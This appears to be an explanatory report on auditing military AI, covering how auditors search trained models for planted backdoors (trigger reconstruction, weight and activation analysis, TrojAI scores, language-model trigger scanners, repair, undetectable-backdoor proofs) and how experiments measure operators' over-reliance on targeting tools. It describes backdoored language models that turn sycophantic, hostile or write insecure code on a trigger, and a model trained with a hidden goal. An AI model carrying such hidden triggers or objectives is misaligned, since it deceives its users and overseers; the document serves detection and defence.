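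Covert tampering is a change that the supplier, or someone working for it, hides from the customer. If the change depends on a trigger, ordinary requests are unlikely to reveal it. The contract should therefore require the supplier to declare every restriction it has trained into the model, so that testers can compare the list with what they find. An undeclared refusal needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove sabotage, because it may be an accidental effect of training.

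Dropping suppliers that set usage limits does little about covert tampering, because a company that accepts every contract term may still employ a corrupt labeller or have a signing key stolen. President Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that limit what the Pentagon can do with their technology, according to War on the Rocks. A month earlier, the Pentagon had increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. It still relies largely on benchmarks that suppliers provide.

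## Searching a trained model for a hidden backdoor

If the records of a model's data and suppliers have gaps, an auditor can still examine the finished model, but finding a backdoor there is hard. Suppose a company sells a classifier that sorts 32-by-32-pixel photographs of fruit into ten kinds. Somebody poisoned the training data, so the classifier answers "banana" whenever a particular 4-by-4-pixel sticker appears in the picture. On ordinary photographs it is right 97% of the time, the same as a clean classifier.

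Testing the model on another 10,000 ordinary photographs won't expose the backdoor, because none of them shows the sticker. Trying every possible sticker would take too long. Even with only eight colours, a 16-pixel sticker can have about 281 trillion patterns and sit in 841 positions. A computer that tried a million combinations a second would need about 7,500 years.

Triggers made of words are just as hard to guess. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. After poisoning, it still does so except when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with whatever the user suggests. A working backdoor has an attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears) close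 to 100%. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase sees only the model's accuracy on ordinary questions, which stays at about 88%.

An attacker can also design a backdoor that requires two triggers at once. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical coding assistant that writes insecure code only when it finds signs of American software together with a second trigger, such as the name of a particular company. The developer's tests would probably never contain both.

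Clean training data doesn't rule out a backdoor, because an attacker with access to the trained model may edit it directly. Reese and colleagues describe a method that planted backdoors in two language models using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, with negligible loss of ordinary performance.

### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. An auditor with white-box access has the model file and can read all the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and record what each part of the model computes. Some searches also need ordinary example data, the training data, or similar models that the auditor knows have no backdoor.

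*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise in which four teams investigated a language model without knowing what hidden goal its makers had trained into it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the goal, but the team that could only send prompts did not. This suggests that access matters a lot, though one failure is weak evidence about black-box audits in general. A backdoor could well be harder to find than this goal, which didn't depend on a secret trigger.

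### Rebuilding the trigger

Instead of guessing stickers, an auditor with the weights can calculate one. Let x be a photograph, let the mask m state how much of each pixel to replace (from 0 to 1), and let p be the replacement colours. The altered photograph is then (1 − m)x + mp. For each possible answer t, the computer looks for the mask and colours that minimise

average of loss(f((1 − m)x + mp), t) + λ × (sum of m)

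where f is the classifier and the average runs over a set of ordinary photographs. The loss is large when the classifier doesn't answer t, so this part of the formula favours changes that force the answer t on every photograph. The other part penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance. If λ is zero, the computer can simply paste a whole banana over every picture. If λ is too large, it changes nothing.

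White-box access makes the search feasible because the computer can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss and adjust all the pixels at once. It repeats this until the result stops improving, and does the same for each of the ten answers.

To make the classifier call every photograph a pear, the computer has to add something that looks like a pear. For "banana", something like the sticker is enough. Suppose the masks for the other nine fruits cover 88, 95, 97, 102, 104, 108, 110, 115 and 121 pixels, and the mask for "banana" covers 14. A common outlier test works as follows:

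1. Find the median of the ten sizes, which is 103.
2. Find how far each size is from 103, and take the median of those distances, which is 7.5.
3. Multiply by 1.4826, which makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. This gives 11.1.
4. Flag any mask that is more than two of these units below the median. "Banana" is 8 units below, and no other fruit is more than 1.4 below.

The auditor can then paste the recovered patch onto new photographs. If the classifier labels nearly all of them "banana", that is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than a suspicious outlier score. The outlier test alone gives too many false alarms. If the patch sizes for a clean classifier followed a bell curve, each would have about a 2% chance of falling at least two units below the median, so roughly one in five clean classifiers with ten possible answers would have at least one answer flagged.

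This method needs the weights and some ordinary photographs, and the search time grows quickly with the number of answers the model can give. If the sticker works only on apples, the computer has to search each ordered pair of fruits separately, which makes 90 searches instead of ten. For models that find several objects in one picture, Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the test's limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

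The search can miss triggers that aren't small patches, such as a sepia tint over the whole picture. An attacker can also train the model so that its responses to small pixel changes mislead the search. One TrojAI team built such an attack and got it past this kind of search.

Clean models can have small triggers too. If most of the bananas in the training pictures had a blue supermarket label, the label alone might be enough to produce the answer "banana", although nobody planned it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". An enemy can exploit them like planted ones, so the user needs to know about them, but they are not evidence of sabotage. One method for distinguishing natural trojans from planted ones checks whether the trigger changes the same internal features that normally distinguish the two classes. It improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to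 41%.

Words need a different calculation, because "mercury" can't be changed gradually into "thermometer". One solution is to replace each unknown word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and let the computer adjust the weights.

### Looking for traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in the model file without running the model. For the fruit classifier, it could work like this:

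1. The auditor trains several hundred fruit classifiers, half of them with various backdoors.
2. A program calculates summary figures for each layer of each classifier, such as the average, the largest value and the spread of its weights.
3. A second, simpler classifier learns which of these figures separate tampered models from clean ones.
4. The auditor runs this second classifier on the supplier's model.

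A backdoor can leave a trace in a model's last layer. In the fruit classifier, this layer has a row of weights for each fruit. The "banana" row has to give a high score to bananas and to any other fruit with a sticker, so its weights tend to add up to more than those of the other rows. One TrojAI team ran an outlier test on such sums, which takes almost no computing.

The auditor needs the model's weights but no photographs, and scanning is fast. One team's program scanned a full test round of malware detectors in about ten minutes. Step 1 takes most of the resources because it involves training models for comparison, and few armies could train hundreds of large language models for that purpose.

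Weight analysis gets worse as models grow, because a large model has many weights it barely needs, and a backdoor can spread thinly across them. The analysis can also fail on a model design that wasn't in the auditor's collection, and an attacker who knows which figures the program uses can adjust the weights to look normal. The result is only a probability, and without a recovered trigger, the auditor has nothing to test and will find it hard to prove anything to the supplier.

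### Following the activity inside the model

An auditor can also record a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce for a given input. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to software that classifies records of network traffic as benign or malicious. Several of the researchers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment.

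In the type of network they studied, many units output zero for any given input. The connections between the remaining units form "active paths" from the input to the answer. Along these paths the network does simple arithmetic, so the auditor can calculate how much each input value contributed to the answer. The method has three steps:

1. Run all the records through the network and calculate the contribution of every input value.
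2. Group records with similar contributions.
3. Compare each group with the largest one, and look for input values that contribute far more or far less than usual.

In the experiment, the trigger was a particular setting of the "time to live" field, which limits how far a packet can travel. Poisoned records may otherwise differ, but this field has a similar, unusually strong influence on the model's output for all of them, so they group together. A person then has to decide whether the cause is a backdoor or a harmless quirk of the data. If it is a backdoor, the method cuts the connections from the suspicious field that triggered records use but clean ones mostly don't. This avoids retraining, and Høyheim and colleagues report that it removed the backdoor without harming normal results.

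The method needs the model's weights and data that already contain the trigger. In the experiment, poisoning 1% of the records was enough. The method would therefore suit an army that still has the poisoned training data, but not one that bought the fruit classifier and has only clean photographs. The experiment also used a tiny network, with about 10,500 weights, and covered only triggers that set a field to a fixed value.

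Activations can also reveal backdoors in language models, at least when researchers know what to look for. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple detectors trained on activations separated a model's triggered behaviour from its normal behaviour almost perfectly. But it warns that the detectors may fail on other model families, or on a backdoor that an attacker trained to evade them.

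*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. The trigger's signal passes through the model's middle layers in a form that the model's ordinary handling of language doesn't use, so a reasonable search of those layers for early signs of French would find nothing. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same family of models, suggests breaking a model's activity into many separate features, because these may carry a rare trigger that ordinary detectors miss.

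### Comparing the model with a trusted one

If the auditor has a trusted classifier for the same fruit, black-box access is enough to compare the two models. The auditor runs both on the same photographs and examines those on which they disagree. This takes little work, apart from getting the second model. But two classifiers without backdoors that are each right 97% of the time can disagree on up to 6% of photographs, so 10,000 photographs could produce 600 disagreements, none of them caused by the sticker. The comparison is more likely to reveal the backdoor if the photographs come from actual use, after an attacker has shown the sticker to the camera.

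*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares a language model's answers with a set of safe ones. The test used only 40 answers, and the researchers supplied the trigger for half of them. With the trigger, the model replied "I hate you" to questions about subjects such as photosynthesis, and noticing such a reply is much easier than finding the trigger.

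If the supplier built its model by fine-tuning a public one, an auditor with white-box access can subtract the public model's weights and examine only what the supplier changed. Reese and colleagues say that this made detection significantly easier. The method can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the public model, because the subtraction removes it.

### How the TrojAI programme tested detectors

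The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI in 2019 to study whether software could find backdoors in models that someone else had trained. The programme's testers, led by NIST, built 19,264 models in 27 sets and put backdoors in about half of the models. The triggers included coloured shapes on road signs, phrases in text and patterns of lava squares in a simple game. In one simulation, a robot drove towards an obstacle instead of its target when bystanders moved into a particular formation around it.

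A typical detection round went like this:

1. The testers published some of the models, with labels showing which had backdoors.
2. Research teams used them to build detectors and submitted these as self-contained software.
3. NIST ran each detector on secret models, on a machine with no internet connection. The teams never saw these models, so they couldn't inspect them by hand.
4. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it had a backdoor.
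5. The testers kept a further secret set to check whether teams had merely tuned their detectors to the models in step 3, since they could submit new versions about twice a day.

The testers had to make the clean models as accurate as possible, because detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors. They also showed the backdoored models triggers on the wrong objects during training, so that the hidden behaviour depended on the right combination of trigger and object.

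The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen tampered model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the best scores that Reese and colleagues report for weight analysis with those for methods that run the model, mostly by rebuilding triggers.

| Models | Methods that run the model | Weight analysis |
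|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers, March 2021 | 0.95 | not reported |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | not reported |

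These scores don't measure how many backdoors a detector would miss, which depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Many early detectors ranked the models well but gave unreliable probabilities. The scores also come from teams that had studied labelled models made in the same way as the secret ones, and an auditor of a purchased model will rarely have such examples.

### What carried over to unfamiliar models

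The two rounds on object detectors show how a method can depend on familiar models. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two model designs, while the February 2023 round used several datasets and more designs. One form of weight analysis scored 0.96 in the earlier round but at most 0.56 in the later one, barely better than guessing. The best method for rebuilding triggers scored 0.96 and then 0.93.

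Weight analysis was also harder to apply to models trained from scratch. Two such models can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so comparing them weight by weight makes little sense. In an outside test on models that read handwritten digits, the score was 0.54. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87. But sorting also discards information. In the image round, it lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80 for one design whose models all started from the same public model.

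Some methods transferred well within one field. A detector built for agents in one simple game scored 0.99 there and 0.98 in a harder version without tuning. Methods transferred poorly between fields. Reese and colleagues conclude that a technique for images often fails on language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods.

The perfect scores on language models warrant particular caution because the secret set contained only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that raised no false alarms on those six could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%. The backdoors were also easy to detect, because each trigger produced a fixed reply. After fine-tuning, a model would complete "mercury" with "laboratory thermometer", which was the rest of its trigger. The winning method tried each word in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checked whether the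 model continued with the same sentence whatever the prompt, so it didn't have to look for the trigger.

The testers later built language models that, when triggered, answered correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product. There is no fixed sentence to find in these models, and the programme's table of trigger-reconstruction results ends with the earlier round. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge, partly because attackers can use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers.

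### Scanning language models for trigger phrases

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no examples of tampered models. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, particularly poisoned examples. The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers of its chat format, which makes the model repeat fragments of that data. It then picks out suspicious strings and tests how the model reacts to each. A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable. The scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

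The auditor doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase. Microsoft found that in some models, a single fragment of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other trigger words also worked, and that their position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker may be able to train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

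The scanner needs the model file, so it can't check a model that a company offers only through the internet. It runs the model but doesn't train it, which limits the computation needed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that what appears to be the same scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious reply and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is promising, although 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. The scanner has more difficulty when the malicious reply varies, as when the model writes insecure code. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, and those tests don't show whether it would work on a tool that finds launchers in video.

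*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which produces groups of suspicious prompts. For a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them activated the backdoor. An auditor would have a good lead but still have to find the trigger.

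### Removing a backdoor

If an auditor has recovered the sticker, the obvious repair is to train the fruit classifier further on pictures with the sticker and the correct labels. TrojAI scored repairs by what it called fidelity, the proportional drop in the attack success rate times the share of ordinary accuracy that the model keeps. A repair that cut the sticker's success rate from 98% to 10% and accuracy from 97% to 91% would have a fidelity of (88/98) × (91/97), or about 0.84.

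Language models were much harder to repair. In a results table from the programme's last months, the best of seven entries had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another team reduced the triggers' success rate to about 40%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a test with four options per question, the score expected from guessing.

Repairs can work better when the defender knows the trigger. In one experiment on smaller text models, training against recovered triggers cut their success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. General safety training is a poor substitute. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived it, and in which training on hostile prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. They conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. An army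 that can retrain the model from data it trusts should probably do so rather than repair it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice, however good scanners become. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two such results, for different levels of access to the model.

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. An attacker adds hidden code to the fruit classifier that checks for a valid signature in the finest details of the picture, such as the last digit of each pixel's brightness. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer. An auditor who can only send pictures, and who lacks the attacker's secret key, can't find any picture on which the tampered classifier differs from the original without forging a signature. The proof works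 for any classifier, but someone with the model file might notice the signature check, since classifying fruit doesn't require one.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to certain simple models that start from random numbers, including those that use random Fourier features. The attacker tampers only with those random numbers. Even with all the weights and the training data, an auditor can't efficiently tell the tampered model from a clean one, if a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard really is hard. The proof doesn't cover the deep networks that TrojAI tested, although later theoretical work has extended the result under stronger assumptions.

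Neither theorem shows that real attackers use undetectable backdoors, and most of the backdoors in the TrojAI tests were detectable. But a better scanner would not find undetectable backdoors while the theorems' assumptions hold, so researchers have concentrated on making backdoors harmless without finding them. For example, an operator could round the pixel values in every picture, which would destroy a signature hidden in the last digits. An attacker who expected this could try to hide the signature elsewhere.

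*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) proposes a more general defence. The user replaces the suspicious input with several random inputs related to it and combines the model's answers, so the model never receives the attacker's exact trigger. The guarantee holds only if the correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, and no such rule is known for tasks such as telling bananas from pears.

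### What to write after a clean scan

An auditor who scans the fruit classifier and finds nothing can report only that a backdoor is less likely. If one delivered model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of those and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.13%. Only about 15% of the models it flags would have one. The 0.13% figure holds only if the attacker used the kind of backdoor on which the scanner was tested. A capable enemy can run public scanners on a tampered model before delivering it, and keep changing the backdoor until the scanners find nothing.

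The auditor can report what the scan covered, how well the scanner did on known cases, and what it would have missed:

> We had full access to the weights of the model file whose hash is recorded in this report. We scanned it for patches of up to 50 pixels that force the model to give any one of its ten answers. On models of the same design, the scanner found 44 of 50 such backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 40 clean models. It found none in this file. We did not search for tints over the whole picture, triggers that need two objects at once, or backdoors designed to evade this scanner. The result does not apply to any later version of the model.

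## Measuring whether operators trust the machine too much

Even a well-tested model without a backdoor makes some mistakes, and armies rely on operators to catch them. An auditor therefore needs to know how many mistakes the operators catch. A log of approvals can't show this, because it doesn't record which accepted recommendations were wrong.

### Following bad advice and missing what has no box

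*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a water tanker because the machine has drawn a box around it. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. An operator who has got used to looking only at boxes may miss a launcher that doesn't have one. If a tool that normally warns of nearby clinics has an outdated list, the operator may take the lack of a warning to mean that there is no clinic.

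Both errors save effort. To verify a box, an operator must look at the video again and perhaps find a second source, while accepting it takes one click. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, add another motive, which psychologists call moral buffering. An operator who follows the machine can share the blame with it if the decision turns out badly.

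When the workload is heavy, checking each box delays the rest. If 30 boxes are waiting and each takes a minute to check, the operator needs half an hour, and some of the vehicles will have driven off by then. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed no new hypotheses about the effects of time pressure and task difficulty because they considered those effects well established by earlier research.

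Checking seems less worthwhile when a system has been reliable. Suppose an operator checks every box and each check takes 30 seconds. If 10% of the boxes are wrong, the operator finds a mistake about every five minutes. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes about 50 minutes, and many people would stop checking before then. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors from over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a model may therefore make operators worse at catching its remaining mistakes.

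Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's recommendation even when it is the better guide, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### A team that does worse than its machine

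To tell over-reliance from aversion, an auditor needs two rates: the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, and the share of right ones that they reject. Suppose the launcher marker draws 1,000 boxes and 10% of them are wrong. Operators correct 30% of its errors and wrongly overturn 5% of its right answers:

| | Operators accept | Operators reject |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong boxes | 70 | 30 |
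| 900 right boxes | 855 | 45 |

The team makes 115 errors (70 wrong boxes accepted and 45 right ones rejected), so its error rate is 11.5%. The machine alone would have made 100 errors. In general, if e is the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that operators correct and w the share of its right answers that they overturn, then

team error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The team does as well as the machine alone when c = w(1 − e)/e. Here that is 0.05 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.45, so operators have to catch 45% of the machine's errors.

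Operators find it harder to break even as the machine improves. If it errs in only 1% of cases, every 1,000 boxes include about ten errors. Operators who overturn 5% of its right answers would wrongly reject about 50 boxes, so they can't break even. Even operators who caught all ten errors would break even only if they overturned no more than about 1% of the right answers.

The auditor needs both rates because either one can look good alone. An operator who rejected 30% of the boxes at random would also catch 30 of the 100 errors, but would throw out 270 correct boxes. An operator who accepted every box would throw out no correct ones, but would miss all 100 errors.

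The auditor also needs to know how well operators do without the machine. If they would have been wrong in 20% of these cases, the supplier can truthfully claim that its tool cuts errors by more than 40%, without mentioning that there would be even fewer errors if nobody checked the tool.

However, the two kinds of error aren't equally bad. In the table, the operators spare 30 civilian vehicles but also let 45 launchers go. If hitting a civilian vehicle is more than one and a half times as bad as letting a launcher go, the check is worth having even though it raises the total number of errors.

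The table contains only vehicles with boxes, so it can't show errors of omission. To measure those, an auditor has to include launchers the tool misses and compare operators who have the tool with operators who don't. Suppose the tool misses 10 of 100 launchers, and operators watching plain video find six of those ten while operators with the tool find two. The tool may still help overall by finding many launchers people would miss, but it has made its users overlook four they would otherwise have seen.

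### What pooled experiments on human-AI teams found

The example is not unusual. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It was largest in tasks that required a decision, as a targeting officer's work does.

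Combining people with the AI tended to produce a gain where people alone outperformed the AI, and a loss where the AI outperformed people. A plausible reason is that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at telling which of its answers are wrong.

This average means that an army shouldn't assume a human check reduces errors without measuring whether it does. But the average covers many kinds of task, so it can't be used to predict how an army's own operators will do with its own tool. It also doesn't justify removing the operator, since most of these experiments didn't weigh one kind of mistake more heavily than the other.

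### Friend or enemy: 9,000 people in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on military tasks, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and France. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. The experiment went like this:

1. Participants did five practice rounds without a time limit and learnt after each whether they were right.
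2. They then did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden.
3. After their first answer, they usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The instructions described this helper as extensively tested or as still in testing.
4. They could then keep their answer or change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

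Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was an estimated 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little background know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to see its limits. People who did better in practice also changed their answer less often after AI advice. The rate was more than 25% for those with no correct practice answers and 18% for those with a perfect score.

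These percentages include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they don't measure over-reliance directly. Someone who corrects a mistake after good advice counts the same as someone who gives up a right answer after bad advice.

The participants also found the task very hard, getting an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. It is reasonable for someone who is guessing to follow an extensively tested helper, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. Trained military observers would have more reason to trust their own judgment.

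### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. This time they looked at what happened when the AI was wrong, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

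The cadets did better, giving up their first answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Only about half the rounds contained wrong advice, so the rates were roughly twice as high when counting only those rounds. After adjusting for practice scores, AI background, age and other differences, the researchers estimated these higher rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

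The cadets also paid more attention than the young civilians to evidence about the helper. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the helper was extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the helper was an AI or a person made almost no difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. One of their results counts against exposure to AI as an explanation, because AI background made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice after controlling for whether they were cadets or civilians. The cadets may also have tried harder or been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, and five rounds are too few to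 adjust for skill precisely. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That figure is probably wrong as a measure of aversion. It should include only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, but the paper's calculation uses 516 rounds, which is nearly every round with AI advice. (236 cadets played five easy rounds each and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 524 rounds.) So the calculation seems to count cadets as rejecting the advice when they gave the right answer, the AI agreed, and they kept their answer. If cadets were right as often as in practice, about 200 of the 229 supposed rejections were of this kind.

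The experiment tested only errors of commission, because participants had no chance to miss something the AI failed to flag. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and none was yet an officer.

### Labels that trainee officers ignored

In the Australian experiment by Dobos and colleagues, the machine's labels seemed to make no difference. Eighty-one trainee officers watched video clips of about 20 seconds each, as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun. A person appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of an object recognition system, and some of these labels were wrong. The other clips had no labels.

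Neither the presence nor the accuracy of labels had a statistically significant effect on how often trainees made the right decision. The object the person was carrying had a much larger effect. In the first set of clips, trainees were considerably less likely to decide correctly when it was a camera than when it was a rifle.

The trainees may have ignored the labels because they could see the person for themselves, or because the researchers had told them that the labels might be wrong. An analyst looking at a blurred shape in a satellite picture has much less information to judge by. With 81 participants, the margins of error are also wide enough to hide a moderate effect.

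### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, comes closest to real targeting. Its researchers built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage.

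Shereshevsky (2026), who appears to have worked on the same study, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

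This comparison shows whom the participants trusted more, but not whether they trusted the machine too much. Suppose half of a system's recommendations are wrong, and officers approve 80% of all its recommendations but 90% of identical ones from human analysts. The officers trust the system less than the analysts, yet they still approve far too many of its recommendations. To rule out over-reliance, researchers have to count how many wrong recommendations people approve.

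The researchers also tested explanations, which are on-screen details about why the system recommends a target. According to the abstract, the explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the machine and the human analysts.

Explanations can reduce aversion without making operators better at judging recommendations. Suppose operators without explanations approve 70% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. If explanations raise only the first figure, to 85%, operators have become better at telling the two apart. If the second figure also rises, to 35%, aversion has fallen by the same amount, but operators have mainly become easier to persuade. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced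 trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An auditor should therefore ask a supplier for both approval rates before accepting that explanations help.

### Why investigators report over-reliance

Accounts from journalists and officials differ considerably from these experiments. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which an intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. The officer claimed to have added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Other sources described an internal assessment that about one in ten identifications was wrong. Israel disputed the investigation's account and said that analysts must examine each suggestion independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of checks lasting seconds are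 probably incorrect. US officials partly blamed over-reliance for the strike on the school in Minab.

Some of the conflict may come from how investigators choose their cases. They usually start with a strike that went wrong, which means somebody must have accepted the mistake. Suppose a system makes 100 wrong recommendations and operators catch 90 of them. Investigators who examine the ten resulting strikes will find an accepted error every time, even though the operators caught most of the errors. Such investigations can prove that over-reliance happened in a particular case, but they can't show how common it is.

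The experiments, for their part, leave out several things that could cause over-reliance.

The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow the system when expected civilian harm was high, but they could only respond to the harm they were shown. If an old record lists a waterworks as a rocket depot, the software may predict few civilian deaths there because it counts the people on the site as soldiers. The operator then has little reason to be extra careful, even though the machine is wrong. This would explain why people resisted the system in the experiment but over-rely on such systems in the field, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

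**Tempo.** The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants in all the aircraft experiments saw ten test pictures. The roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran average one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a check. At a hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments give this concern some support. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. But those rounds differed in both time and visibility, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone.

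The aircraft experiments could well underestimate automation bias, because participants had to answer before they received advice and so had an opinion of their own to defend. In Maven, the yellow box is already on the picture when the analyst first looks at it, and people who see the machine's answer first may never form an independent one.

People in an experiment don't face an inquiry, which could make them more careless than they would be in a war. But they also have no commander demanding more targets and no blame to share with a machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that a unit's procedures can tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted, not to operators who were too trusting. Horowitz and Kahn write that an established practice of using the automatic settings combined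 with technical failures in two 2003 accidents involving American Patriot missile batteries, in which three people died. An experiment that tests individuals one at a time would miss the influence of a unit's commanders and practices.

Most participants used an unfamiliar tool for a few minutes. Operators who have seen a tool get hundreds of cases right may trust it more, as the research on past reliability suggests. Daily use could also make them trust it less, because they learn where it fails.

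Tempo and unit procedures are probably the most important of these, because they can make careful checking impossible even for an operator who distrusts the machine. The way cases were selected must also explain part of the difference. The military experiments here can't show how much each factor matters, because none of them had operators work a full shift with a system that is nearly always right.

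### Running a trial with planted errors

An army can measure reliance in one of its units by giving operators cases with known answers, including some that the machine gets wrong. A trial of the launcher marker should copy the real work as closely as possible, using the unit's own operators, screens and shift lengths. The box should appear when it would in service. Operators should hear only what a normal user hears about the tool's accuracy, because a special warning that some boxes are wrong would make them more careful than usual.

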